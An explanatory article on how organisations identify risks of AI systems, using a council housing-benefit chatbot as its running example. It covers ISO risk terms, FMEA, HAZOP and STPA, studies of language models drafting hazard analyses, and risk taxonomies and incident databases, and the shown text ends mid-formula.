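# Identifying the Risks of AI Systems Through System Evaluation, Stakeholder Discussion and User Reviews

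## What it means to identify the risks of an AI system

Risk identification is the step in which an organisation works out what could go wrong with an AI system. Developers do it before they release a product, and buyers such as hospitals, banks and city councils do it before they use one. The law now requires it for some kinds of system. An AI system includes the model, which is the trained program at its centre, and the software, data, people and procedures through which the model operates.

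The term "risk identification" comes from general risk management. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management — Vocabulary* (2022), which adopts an International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard unchanged, defines it as the "process of finding, recognizing and describing risks". The next step is risk analysis, in which people estimate how likely each risk is and how bad it would be. In risk evaluation, they compare that estimate with the level of risk they are willing to accept. Mitigation means changing something to make the harm less likely or less severe.

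Suppose a city council plans a chatbot to answer tenants' questions about housing benefit, a payment that helps people on low incomes with their rent. The software will search the council's guidance leaflets, and a language model will write answers from the passages it finds. A member of staff identifies a risk during planning when she points out that nobody has the job of removing old leaflets, so the chatbot could give a tenant last year's deadline for a claim, and the tenant could lose money. The team would analyse this risk by estimating how many tenants ask about deadlines and how much a late claim costs them, and mitigate it by assigning someone to replace the leaflets every month.

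The later steps cannot address a risk that the first step missed. ISO defines residual risk as the risk that remains after an organisation has dealt with its risks, and notes that this can include risks nobody has identified. A council's risk register records the identified risks and who is handling each. Even if every entry has a solution, the council's chatbot can still cause tenants to apply three weeks late if nobody identified that risk.

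In practice, the steps overlap. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) uses "risk assessment" to mean identification and analysis, while the ISO vocabulary also includes evaluation. Many techniques serve several steps at once, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. Testing is especially hard to assign to a single step. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) classifies red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm, as analysis, but also counts tests for dangerous capabilities as part of thorough identification. Both choices are defensible, because a tester measuring a known error can find one that nobody had listed, and so identify a new risk whatever the purpose of the test.

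### From risk source to harm

A description of a risk has to connect something about the system to something that happens to a person, so "wrong answers" is not enough. Four terms describe the links between the two.

| Term | Meaning | In the housing-benefit chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk source | An element that can give rise to risk, alone or with others | Nobody has the job of replacing old leaflets |
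| Hazard | A condition or system state that can lead to harm | The document store holds a leaflet with last year's deadline |
| Event | Something that happens, or an expected thing that does not | A tenant reads the old date and applies three weeks late |
| Harm | Damage to people, groups, organisations or society | She loses three weeks of benefit and falls behind with her rent |

The hazard can sit in the document store for months without hurting anyone, so it is worth looking for hazards before any harm occurs. ISO defines a hazard broadly, as a "source of potential harm", and allows that a hazard can also be a risk source. Ziosi and colleagues use a narrower definition, in which a hazard is a property, condition or state that can itself do damage, like high voltage. Other risk sources, such as unclear authority over decisions or poor data, are not harmful in themselves but generate risk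 through the way an organisation or system works.

Events include omissions. If the chatbot explains the benefit correctly and never mentions that there is a deadline, the tenant loses the same money.

Hazard analysis, the systematic search for hazards in a design, uses two narrower terms. A failure mode is a way in which a component or step can fail to do its job, such as the search function returning nothing for a misspelt word. An unsafe control action is an instruction or decision that leads to a hazard because it is missing, wrong, mistimed or lasts for the wrong length of time. An example is the chatbot telling a tenant to wait for a letter before she applies, which can happen even if every component works as its makers intended.

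Standards disagree about whether to define risk in terms of harm. ISO defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and its vocabulary is for risks that organisations face. Under that definition, a council whose stated objective is to shorten its telephone queues could leave the tenant's lost money off its list of risks. Ziosi and colleagues therefore give priority to a separate safety standard, ISO/IEC Guide 51, which defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. A note in the ISO vocabulary does tie objectives to the needs and expectations of everyone with an interest, but the organisation has to make that connection itself. Starting from harm is safer for a system that advises the public. *Framing Risk* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists individuals, groups, communities, organisations, society, the environment and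 the planet as those that can be harmed, and warns that the people harmed are not always the system's users. The tenant's children, for example, could be harmed without ever using the council's system.

### Technical and non-technical risks

Technical risks arise from how the system works, and include errors, biased outputs, security holes and failures under unusual inputs. Non-technical risks arise from the system's use and setting, and include breaches of the law, loss of rights, damage to people's work and misplaced trust. Irigoyen and colleagues found this split to be common in the classifications they reviewed. One of these classifications is an IBM catalogue, which Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues (2025) describe in *AI Risk Atlas*. It groups risks by whether they originate in the input, in inference (the model's computation of an answer), in the output or outside the technology.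 The catalogue has since grown, and *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) lists its categories as training data, inference, output, non-technical and agentic, the last for systems that act with some independence.

One defect can involve both a technical error and a legal and social harm. The wrong deadline is a technical error, which an engineer can find by comparing the chatbot's answers with correct ones. The lost claim is a legal and social harm, because the tenant loses an entitlement and may fall into rent arrears. The engineer's results might show that 97 per cent of answers are correct without distinguishing a wrong opening hour from a wrong deadline. A benefits caseworker would see the difference at once but might not know how often the error occurs.

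The technical label "hallucination" also does not cover every wrong answer. Bagehorn and colleagues' entry for it covers content that is inaccurate "with respect to the model's training data or input". This includes a deadline that the model invented, but not one that it copied correctly from an outdated leaflet, because that answer matches its input. A team that tests only whether answers agree with the documents will miss the copied error.

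Such rule changes do happen. In November, *Landlords are still rejecting tenants because they're on benefits* (Elton, 2026) reported that the Renters' Rights Act had six months earlier made it illegal for landlords in England to turn people away just for receiving benefits. A chatbot with older guidance could tell a tenant that such a refusal was lawful. AI tools already disagree about housing questions. *AI tools provide inconsistent rental property advice* (Loc, 2026) described an estate agency's comparison in which three major AI platforms gave different guidance on costs, tenancy rules and safety checks.

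Some non-technical risks arise even when the system has no defects. Tenants may type details of their illnesses into a chatbot that answers perfectly, and the council may have no lawful reason to store those details. Tenants may also stop calling the advice line, where a caseworker would have noticed that they qualified for a second payment.

### Model and system, plan and build

The council will probably buy its language model from a company that supplies the same model to banks and games studios. That company can test the model for years without coming across the old leaflet, because only the council's system contains it. NIST says more generally that a model's developer and the organisation that puts it to a specific use can see different risks, and that the developer often does not know what the use will be.

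Current practice nevertheless focuses mainly on the model. In a volume from the US National Academies, Laura Weidinger of Google DeepMind described a review of evaluation practice which found that most evaluations examine the model in isolation. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the safety frameworks of many leading AI companies likewise deal mainly with what models can do and tend to do, and less systematically with how customers configure and use them.

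The risks of a planned system can also differ from those of the working product. Canada's federal government assesses risks partly from the plan. Irigoyen and colleagues report that every federal project that automates a decision about people must complete an online questionnaire before any code ships, with 51 questions on risk and 34 on mitigation. The questions cover topics such as the design's purpose, the data sources and the arrangements for human fallback, and a team can answer many of them from documents. Changes are easy to make at that stage. But the plan doesn't show where the finished software departs from it. For example, the housing chatbot's plan may state that the software checks for new leaflets every night, while the software as built copied them only once, on the day of installation.

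### Three sources of evidence

One way to identify risks is to examine the system itself. Before the software can run, analysts can review the design and consider how each part might contribute to harm. Once it runs, they can test it. In an offline evaluation, they give it prepared inputs with no live users involved, perhaps 500 questions about benefits with answers that caseworkers have checked. In red-teaming, they try to make it fail. Testing can expose failures before they harm anyone, and testers can repeat it after every change, but what they find depends on the questions they thought to ask. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the central part of a voluntary framework that the agency is now revising, therefore recommends that organisations demonstrate performance under conditions similar to actual use.

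Stakeholders are another source of information about risks. A stakeholder is anyone who builds, runs, uses or is affected by the system, including people who never use it. For the chatbot, that means the developers, the caseworkers who will handle the resulting claims, tenants, and landlords waiting for rent. For self-driving cars, Ziosi and colleagues cite a standard that lists taxi unions, parking enforcers and disability advocates among the affected groups. Caseworkers know which rules changed in April, and tenants know what they would do with a confusing answer, but neither can easily foresee how software they have never seen will behave. Many frameworks recommend that organisations consult affected people, but Ziosi and colleagues find that systematic methods for doing so remain limited or little used.

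The remaining source is what users report after using this system or a similar one, in reviews, ratings, complaints and accounts of incidents. These reports come from real circumstances that no designer or tester arranged, and they can reveal harm on a scale that a small trial would miss. In a survey by the comparison service Uswitch, reported in Advanced Television's *Research* (2026), 23 per cent of AI users in the UK said that incorrect chatbot advice had caused them a real problem. Because this commercial survey relies on people's own accounts, it is better evidence that the problem exists than of its exact size. User reports also miss errors that people don't notice, which matters for benefits advice because a tenant who never learns that the deadline was wrong won't report it.

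The sources overlap in field testing, where researchers learn about both the software and its users by observing ordinary people using the system in realistic conditions.

### User reviews before a release

Users cannot review a chatbot that nobody has used, so before release the council relies on reports about similar systems or from limited use of the new one. It may have run an earlier version, or a simple search page whose complaints file contains many questions about deadlines. Another council may already have a benefits chatbot with public reviews. There may be a pilot, in which a few hundred tenants use the new system for a month. In a staged release, the council opens the chatbot to one district and reads users' reports before deciding about the next, so it makes each decision before most tenants have access. It could also run an A/B test, giving two versions to different users and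 comparing the results.

Established guidance supports this use of other people's experience. According to Ziosi and colleagues, AI risk standards recommend using market data, incident reports on similar systems, usability studies and interviews to identify what might happen. NIST lists past uses in similar contexts, public incident reports and outside feedback as grounds for estimating the likelihood and size of an impact, so the same complaint can help identify a risk and then analyze it.

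How far a report applies to a new system depends on what has changed. A complaint about the old search page may still hold if the new chatbot draws on the same leaflets, but may be of little use if it was about a slow server. A review from another city may concern a rule that applies only there. Pilot users who volunteered may be more at ease with computers than the tenants who most need help. It is sensible to treat such a report as a lead and check whether the same fault could arise in the new system.

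### From questionnaires to threat models

Early official methods used little of this evidence. *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared 16 risk assessment frameworks that organisations could use in practice, found through a November 2022 search that excluded academic proposals. Government bodies had issued nine of them, non-governmental organisations six, and Microsoft one. Ten were published or last updated in 2022.

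Thirteen of the 16 laid out a definite procedure, and all thirteen used questionnaires or checklists, typically answered by the team that had built the system. Xia and colleagues called for more objective tools, objecting that such results depend on the assessors' own beliefs and experience. For example, a developer of the housing chatbot who has read the plan will answer in good faith that the system's information is current.

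The frameworks also covered the system's life unevenly. Seven did not specify when to apply them, six could be used throughout, from planning to monitoring, and three concentrated on the early stages, though two of those also extended to testing. Xia and colleagues mapped the contents of these documents but did not measure what share of the real risks an organisation finds by following them. That share is the other sense of a method's coverage, and it is much harder to establish.

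By 2026, developers of general-purpose AI were emphasising different methods. Bengio and colleagues name two prominent ones: threat modelling, a structured process for mapping how a risk could arise, and risk taxonomies, which list categories of risk with examples. Meta uses threat modelling to anticipate misuse of its models, and Anthropic includes it in one of its deployment standards. Bengio and colleagues' table of identification practices lists five others: bug bounties (rewards for people who report flaws), expert consultation, forecasting, scenario planning, and fishbone diagrams, which trace a problem back to its possible causes. They describe consultation as including users and affected communities.

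The selection reflects the purpose of their report, which covers emerging risks from the most capable general-purpose systems and largely leaves subjects such as bias and privacy to others. Bengio and colleagues also caution that evidence on how well risk management works in practice remains limited. A council could still apply both prominent methods. It might use a threat model to consider how a fraudster could collect tenants' bank details through the chatbot, and a taxonomy as a reminder to check for invented answers. Neither method includes the date a benefit rule changed, so the council would still need a caseworker, a test against the current rules or a complaint to discover the old leaflet.

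## Hazard analysis of a planned system

To look for hazards before any software exists, a team needs a description of what the system is for, a diagram of its parts and an account of who will do what. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and medical devices have long worked from such documents. Their methods set an order for reviewing the design, so that analysts also examine parts nobody was worried about. Researchers who study AI systems have mostly borrowed two of these methods, Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA) and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA).

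### Failure Mode and Effects Analysis

In an FMEA, analysts divide a system or process into small parts and work out how each could fail. For the housing-benefit chatbot, the six steps would be as follows.

1. The analysts list the functions of the system or the steps of the process. One function is to find the leaflet that answers a tenant's question.
2. They list the failure modes of each function. The search might return no leaflet, a leaflet about another benefit, or only the first page of the right one.
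3. They describe the effect of each failure mode and score its severity from 1 to 10. With only the first page, the chatbot may leave out an exception that the council prints on the second.
4. They look for the cause and score how likely the failure is to occur, again from 1 to 10. Perhaps the software that copies the leaflets stops at a page break.
5. They note how anyone would notice the failure and score detection from 1 to 10. A high score means that the failure is hard to notice, so one that staff would spot at once scores 1.
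6. They multiply the three scores, recommend changes and deal with the highest products first.

The product is the Risk Priority Number, which runs from 1 to 1,000:

Risk Priority Number = severity × occurrence × detection

The scoring already belongs to risk analysis.

*Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* (Gilmore and Rowbottom, 2021) describes the use of this method in a hospital that gives radiotherapy to about 350 lung cancer patients a year. Seven people from different professions, one of them a facilitator, agreed on a map of the treatment process. They identified and scored failure modes independently, then met to settle a final list of 36. Working alone first gives junior staff a chance to record a problem before a senior colleague can dismiss it. The hospital could also compare its list with two years of incident reports, which a team whose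 system has never run would not have.

Multiplying the scores can hide the worst failures. Suppose the chatbot could repeat one tenant's messages to another, and so reveal a woman's new address to the violent partner she has left. The team scores this 10 for severity, 1 for occurrence and 3 for detection, which gives 30. The chatbot also sometimes gives the wrong opening hours for the housing office. The team scores that 3, 5 and 2, which also gives 30. The two failures rank equally, although the first could lead to the woman's death and the second only wastes somebody's bus fare. The scores are rankings, not measured quantities, so a severity of 10 is not twice a severity of 5 in any definite sense. There is also no good reason for a catastrophe to drop down the list because staff would notice it quickly.

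One simple safeguard is to review every failure mode with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever the product of its scores. Some fields have also changed the formula. *Process failure mode and effects analysis for external beam radiotherapy* (Kornek and Bert, 2024) adapts Action Priority, a newer ranking that the Automotive Industry Action Group introduced for car manufacturing. The adapted version uses a weighted sum, in which severity can count for more than the other scores.

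### HAZOP guidewords and the four steps of STPA

Chemical engineers use a related method, the Hazard and Operability Study (HAZOP). A team goes through a plant's piping diagram with a short list of guidewords, such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse" and "other than". It combines each guideword with a property of the design to describe a deviation, such as "no flow" or "more pressure", then works out what could cause the deviation, what would follow and which safeguards exist. For the chatbot, combining "other than" with "tenant" would lead the team to consider a landlord who asks about his tenant's claim.

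Analysts use FMEA and HAZOP to look for departures from the design. But according to *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha et al., 2026), most accidents in complex software begin with unsafe interactions among parts that each work as designed. Analysts can look for these interactions with STPA, a method based on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's model of accidents. Its users treat safety as a matter of control. Somebody or something has to keep the system out of dangerous states, and accidents happen when that control is missing or wrong. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) sets out STPA's four steps, which a small analysis of the chatbot can illustrate.

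The analysts first list the stakeholders and what each of them values, then turn those values into losses. For the chatbot, one loss is that a tenant does not get money she is entitled to. Another is that her private information reaches someone who should not have it. The analysts then name the hazards that could lead to each loss. Two hazards could lead to the loss of money: the chatbot gives the tenant a rule that does not apply to her, or a tenant with an urgent deadline is waiting for help that will come too late. The analysts reverse each hazard to get a constraint. The second hazard becomes "no tenant may reach her deadline without a way to apply".

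Next they draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what directs whom. Downward arrows show control actions, such as instructions and decisions, and upward arrows show feedback. A controller can be a program, a person or a whole department. In the council's plan, the benefits policy team tells a web editor about rule changes, and the editor replaces the leaflets. The chatbot advises tenants and passes hard questions to the telephone advice line. Caseworkers process the claims, so they are the first to see that many arrive late. The diagram has no arrow from the caseworkers back to the editor, so the editor, who could correct the leaflet, has no way of learning that it is wrong.

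The third step is to look for unsafe versions of every control action. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong et al., 2023) gives the four standard types, which the table shows for two control actions.

| Type of unsafe control action | The editor replaces a leaflet | The chatbot passes a tenant to the advice line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing | Last year's leaflet stays in place | The chatbot tries to answer a question about an eviction notice itself |
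| Given when it causes a hazard | The editor uploads a draft whose rules never took effect | The tenant's claim is due today and the line has closed |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The new leaflet appears a week before its rules apply | The transfer comes after ten wrong answers |
| Stopped too soon or lasting too long | The editor updates the English leaflet but not the Polish one | The chatbot drops the call before a caseworker picks up |

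Finally, the analysts write loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe control action could come about. Suppose a tenant asks a hard question at six in the evening on the last day for her claim. The chatbot correctly recognises that the question is hard and gives her the telephone number, and the telephone system correctly plays its closing message. The caseworkers start at nine the next morning, as their contracts say, but by then she has missed the deadline. An FMEA that covered the chatbot and the telephone system separately could easily pass both. The loss scenario shows that the designers assumed someone always answers. To fix this, they could give the chatbot the line's opening hours and have it offer an online form that records the date of the claim. The analysts then repeat the analysis with the form included, since it can also go wrong.

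### A trial on text-to-image models

In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) tested whether FMEA and STPA, methods used for aircraft and power stations, could reveal social and ethical risks in generative AI. They studied professional artists' use of text-to-image models, which produce pictures from written descriptions. They followed the standard steps of both methods without adapting them to look for social harm.

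Company engineers would normally do this work and would already know the system, but the researchers, from McGill University and Google Research, had to collect the information first. They held three 90-minute workshops with 15 artists from six countries, and interviewed eight people who had developed or evaluated such models or managed their release. They also read published material on the models. The artists described how they worked and what they valued, and the researchers used this to identify possible losses, such as a loss of creativity or reputation. The interviewees described how development teams divide the work.

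The researchers then chose three scopes and carried out one FMEA and one STPA for each. The lead author spent 10 to 12 hours on each analysis, or 60 to 72 hours in total, not counting the interviews, workshops and comments from three colleagues.

| Scope | What it covered | Failure modes (FMEA) | Unsafe control actions (STPA) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data processing | Filtering collected pictures and captions into a training set | 22 | 22 |
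| Product integration | Combining the model with a filter on users' requests and a filter on finished images | 14 | 16 |
| Use | A filmmaker who generates storyboard images for a client | 11 | 9 |

For data processing, the researchers worked through six filtering steps that Google had published for its Parti model. Of the 22 failure modes, in six the filter caught too little, in six it caught too much, in six it failed altogether and in four it behaved in unintended ways. Twelve had clear social or ethical implications. For instance, if sexual images get past the filters, the finished model may be able to produce sexual pictures of real people without their consent. The other ten concerned the quality of the images.

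One of the twelve came from a seemingly routine step, removing captions that are not in English. A filter that recognises English by its established vocabulary may also remove words that are new or used only by some social groups. Because new words often come from marginalised groups, artists from those groups could later find that the model cannot draw what they describe. Rismani and colleagues were not aware of any earlier wide discussion of this problem for text-to-image models. An engineer who tested the filter on newspaper English would not notice the problem, because the filter would be working as specified.

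The STPA found the same problem and another that the FMEA had missed. In the control structure, a team responsible for ethical and legal questions sets the requirements for filtering, and a product team builds the filters. One unsafe control action was that the requirements reach the product team too late for it to build them in. The researchers connected this delay to all three of their hazards: poor-quality data, harmful content and a lack of diversity. The FMEA could not easily have found this problem because it covered only filtering operations, not communication between teams. The same thing could happen at the council if the contractor finishes the software before the caseworkers send their list of questions that the chatbot must never answer.

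The study's appendix also has a real example of the weakness in the Risk Priority Number. Total failure of the sensitive-data filter scored 10 for severity, 4 for occurrence and 2 for detection, which gives a priority number of 80. Overzealous filtering, which leaves too little data for training, scored 8, 7 and 2, which gives 112. A team that followed this ranking would work on the shortage of data before the leak of personal information.

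The third scope was narrower than its title suggests, because the researchers assumed a seven-step creative process and analysed only three steps, from entering a prompt to choosing an image. Some of the failures they found were everyday, such as an artist being unable to enter a prompt in her own language. Others involved judgement, such as an artist picking an image that could harm a particular audience. The STPA also covered the client, who might explain the film's goals too late.

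These counts do not show how many of a system's hazards analysts can find with these methods. Rismani and colleagues confirmed some of their results against published research, but nobody has checked the full lists against what later went wrong in a product. The researchers call the work a proof of concept. None of them had ten years of experience in safety engineering, and the artists and developers supplied information but did not take part in the analysis. The study is still good evidence that analysts can use the methods to identify social harms without detailed knowledge of the model.

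### Language models as analysts

Outside safety-critical industries, teams rarely carry out such analyses, because they take time and specialist knowledge. Hong and colleagues therefore had OpenAI's GPT-4o do much of the writing for their test case, a small application that recommends hiking trails. They prompted the model to suggest stakeholders, including indirect ones such as local businesses, then each stakeholder's possible losses and the hazards that could lead to each loss. This produced 20 stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. Generating the hazards took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. The model then merged similar hazards under human supervision, which left 50. The researchers say they would not have thought of some of these otherwise, such as the risk of sending walkers into ecologically sensitive areas.

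The length of the list was also a problem. Hong and colleagues report that analyzing an everyday application quickly becomes unmanageable, and they designed safeguards for only three of the 50 hazards. Developers still had to judge which hazards mattered because the model could not determine this.

Nair, Court and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, put more effort into sorting the failure modes that language models generated. They studied the Radiation Planning Assistant, an AI system that outlines organs on a patient's scan and drafts a radiotherapy plan. Experts had already analysed it twice, finding 68 failure modes in one treatment plan and 290 in a wider study. Physicists, quality engineers and software developers then each prompted one of four language models in their own way. The models generated 190 failure modes. The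 team discarded 44 as vague or irrelevant and 67 as duplicates, and kept 79 that were not in the earlier analyses.

The team scored those 79 failures by consensus without consulting the models' scores. Its average Risk Priority Number was 36, against 110 from the models, mostly because the models rated the failures as more severe and harder to detect. Only three of the team's scores passed 125, the threshold for high risk in an earlier study, and all three concerned unclear responsibility. A skipped quality check scored highest, at 360 (8 × 5 × 9). It happens when a staff member assumes that the software or a colleague has already done the check. Two groups of users in South Africa then reviewed the highest-ranking failures. They found several plausible, but said that their own clinics already assign these checks to named professions.

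Experienced staff working with language models found failure modes that two expert analyses had missed. The study did not test how many the same staff would have found in another meeting without the models. Everyone involved had worked with the planning system for at least three years and could tell a sensible suggestion from a silly one. Thomas (2024) had already asked, in *Using ChatGPT for STPA*, whether people need to be able to produce the right hazards themselves before they can get them from ChatGPT.

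Some of the checks researchers have used in place of expert review are misleading. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-4o and Gemini, produce whole HAZOP worksheets from a single piping diagram. Every model scored above 86 per cent for similarity to a worksheet prepared by experts, but only 19 to 37 per cent of the scenarios were valid. Worksheets share a format and vocabulary, so a model can probably match much of the wording while being wrong about how causes lead to consequences.

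Past accidents are an imperfect standard for judging hazard scenarios. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) describes a test of how closely invented scenarios resemble real events in a voluntary reporting system. A plausible accident that has never happened scores poorly on such a test. The reports also include too few catastrophes, because people mostly report events they noticed and survived.

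In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a more demanding test from 3,000 cases in the car industry, all involving a vehicle that accelerates or pulls when it should not. They described the driving situation to nine models, including GPT-5.5, and compared the answers with those of certified safety engineers. Another language model marked the written answers, and its marks agreed closely with engineers' marks on a sample of 180. The models nearly always named the right people at risk. They were much worse at matching the engineers' account of how the accident would unfold, with a best score of 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. They often left out details such as a bend, a slippery surface or the distance to the next car.

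The models' risk ratings were also poor. The best model scored 0.261 out of 1 on a measure that gives rare and common ratings equal weight. When Wu and colleagues asked the models to write out their reasoning first, the results often got worse. The share of hazards that the models wrongly placed in the lowest category, where ordinary quality management is enough, rose from 14.9 to 41.0 per cent. The radiotherapy models, by contrast, had rated risks too high. A team therefore cannot correct a model's scores with a fixed adjustment, and does better to use the model's suggestions but do the scoring itself.

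Ordinary software can at least make sure that a language model doesn't skip any combination of a control action and one of the four unsafe types. In Tetteh and colleagues' tool, the model proposes the controllers and their control actions. A program then creates an entry for each combination, and the model must fill it in or explain why it does not apply. Eight automatic checks look for faults such as vague requirements and citations of standards that may not exist. The tool logs every request to the model and withholds the version for distribution until the errors are fixed or an engineer records a reason for overriding them. It can also run several models and report where their answers differ.

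The amount of output still depended heavily on the model. Across an emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's landing system, GPT-4o produced an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 183. A longer list may contain more real hazards or only more wording, and we cannot tell which from the count alone. The guarantee of completeness also covers only the controllers that the model proposed at the start. If the model misses a controller, the analysis omits all of that controller's unsafe control actions. For example, if it leaves out the council's web editor, the program never opens an entry about an old leaflet. *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) describes a similar division of labour, in which models extracted about 92 per cent of the known answers and simple code produced the combinations.

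The order in which people and models work may also matter. Siddique (2026) argues in *The Competence Shadow* that analysts who read a model's hazard list first tend to search within its categories and spend most of their time checking its entries. They also doubt their own findings if the list omits them, and their managers allow less time for the work because the list appeared so quickly.

Siddique turns this argument into a calculation, assuming that an analyst working alone would find 85 per cent of the hazards and the model 65 per cent. Siddique multiplies the analyst's 0.85 by 0.8 for the narrower search, 0.3 for the time left to explore, 0.7 for self-doubt and 0.6 for the shorter schedule. This lowers the analyst's chance of finding a hazard the model missed to about 0.086, so together they find 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.086, or 68 per cent, which is less than the analyst would find alone. If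 the analyst writes her own list first and the model then suggests additions, they find 90 per cent.

Siddique acknowledges that these inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them in safety work. The figure of 88 per cent for people and a model who work separately and then combine their lists also assumes three analysts, while the 68 per cent assumes one, so the two are not directly comparable. With one analyst, the same formula gives 84 per cent. The practical advice is still worth following because it takes so little time. The council's caseworkers can spend an afternoon on their own list before anyone opens the model's.

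### Scope, open-ended use and changing designs

Analysts find hazards only in the parts of a system they include in their analysis. Rismani and colleagues began their data-processing analysis with datasets that someone had already collected, so they did not examine how the collectors had obtained the pictures. Qi and colleagues found similar gaps in 31 studies that applied STPA to systems with machine learning. Of these, 29 modelled only the system in operation, and all 31 treated the trained model as a single component. A car may brake for a shadow because of what its training images contained, but a diagram of sensors, software and brakes does not include that cause. Qi and colleagues propose an extended method, DeepSTPA, which adds data preparation, training and the layers inside the model to the control structure. This makes the diagram larger and requires information that a buyer such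 as the council would have to get from its supplier.

The analysts' knowledge also limits the analysis, and nobody can prove before release that the list is complete. Siddique expects five experienced engineers to produce five different analyses of the same system, and considers the differences legitimate. A group of software developers could complete every step for the housing chatbot and never learn that tenants in temporary accommodation follow different rules. Rismani and colleagues add that false assumptions in the first diagram carry through to every later step.

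These methods are harder still to apply to open-ended products. An FMEA starts with a list of the system's functions, which engineers can complete for an emergency brake but not for a general-purpose chatbot that does whatever its users ask. Rismani and colleagues limited their analysis of an image model to one imagined filmmaker with one client, but a teacher or a political campaigner would use the same model differently and could cause different losses. Even the council's chatbot will face a wider range of requests than its plan suggests, because tenants will also ask it about debts, repairs and violent neighbours. The council can restrict the chatbot to benefits questions and then analyse what happens when it refuses the others. If the council wants it to help with everything, the analysts have to choose a few typical uses and leave the rest unexamined.

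The model inside the system is also hard to divide into parts. An engineer can assign a function to a valve or a search program, but Rismani and colleagues found it difficult to break a text-to-image model into components with separate functions. Analysts usually treat the whole model as one unreliable part and focus on what surrounds it. This analysis can show that a wrong answer would hurt someone, but the design gives little indication of how often the model will produce one.

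Rismani and colleagues recommend starting the STPA before the FMEA, because a team finds it harder to change how the parts interact than to replace one part. They also recommend revising both analyses after significant changes or near misses. Hong and colleagues included such a change in their analysis of the trail application, in which a data scientist upgrades the language model without checking how the new version works with the trail database. The council might not know about an upgrade, since its supplier could make one without altering any document that the council holds. Its contract would need to require notice of a new model version, so that the analysts can revisit the control structure before tenants start using that version.

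## Lists of known risks, past incidents and language models as sources of ideas

Hazard analysis takes days and needs a diagram of the system. Early in a project, a team may have only a sentence about the intended use, such as "a chatbot will answer tenants' questions about housing benefit from the council's leaflets". With that sentence, the team can still look up risks in published lists, search for past incidents with similar systems, or ask a language model who the system might harm.

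### From a long catalogue to one use

Some risk taxonomies have ten entries and others have thousands, but they give little help in deciding which entries apply to a particular system. That depends on how the system is used. Invented facts are a serious problem in a summary of a legal contract, but may not matter in ideas for a short story. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (Piorkowski, Hind and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to narrow the list.

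The researchers, from IBM, took five risks from the company's AI Risk Atlas: hallucination, toxic output, personal information in the data, restrictions in the model's licence, and prompt injection, in which someone manipulates a model through the text it receives. They asked five AI risk researchers, one of them an author of the paper, when each risk should count as possible. The panel wrote 14 conditions. For example, prompt injection is possible if a malicious user can prompt the model. The IBM team turned the conditions into questions and sorted them by who could answer them and when.

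| Questionnaire | Who answers it | Examples of what it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use | The project owner, while defining the problem | Whether malicious outsiders could send inputs and see the outputs |
| Model onboarding | A data scientist, after choosing a model | Whether anyone screened the training data for hateful content, found any and removed it |
| Use and model | A data scientist, once the use and model are both settled | Whether the model's terms permit this use |

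Piorkowski and colleagues use the example of a chatbot in a tourist attraction's visitor centre. Any visitor can type a question and read the answer, so the first questionnaire flags prompt injection. To assess the risk of toxic output, the data scientist checks the model's documentation, which may not mention screening. In that case, they would flag the risk because there is no evidence against it, but they leave that decision to the organisation. Reviewers then decide which flagged risks matter, using the project owner's written answers about the chatbot's purpose, its users and the people affected.

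A questionnaire like this can find only the risks for which someone has written a condition. The two hallucination conditions the paper quotes concern falsehoods in the training data and text that people supply as input, so the council could answer both correctly without anyone checking the date on a leaflet. The researchers also leave out non-technical risks, such as effects on jobs and communities, because they do not belong to any one part of the system. They present the framework as an initial design and report no trial with users.

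Some evidence suggests that questionnaires help. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023) reports a classroom study in which each team completed one of three prominent questionnaires for an imagined video chatbot, which was either general-purpose or built to interview job applicants. The paper concludes that such questionnaires can prompt people to imagine harms, but notes that they had received little testing.

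Even a list drawn from many sources can have large gaps. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) compared news coverage with a taxonomy based on eight government policies and 16 company policies. GPT-4o summarised the harms described in English-language articles from 27 countries, and two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of these summaries into the taxonomy's categories. They had to add 16 categories, including over-reliance, disruption of service, and harm to mental and emotional health. IBM's catalogue covers one of the additions, environmental damage, so it helps to consult two lists with different origins.

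News coverage also has gaps. Half of the 16,312 articles that reported harms covered societal risks such as job losses and election misinformation, while fewer than 2 per cent covered environmental risks.

### Matching past incidents to a new product

Incident databases collect accounts of AI systems that went wrong, mostly from news reports. Piorkowski and colleagues cite two cases that are close to the council's plan. New York City's government chatbot gave false information about city laws, and Air Canada was found liable for its chatbot's bad advice on plane tickets. A council officer who didn't remember these cases would have to find them among thousands of others.

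Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *RiskLens*, describe a tool that does this search. It draws on 2,034 incidents from a public database called AIAAIC and 10,443 AI products from Product Hunt, a website where companies announce new products. GPT-4o describes every product and incident by the same eight features, such as the type of technology, the field of application and the main group of users. A formula then scores how relevant an incident is to a product:

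relevance = σ(β₁m₁ + … + β₈m₈ + β × similarity + b)

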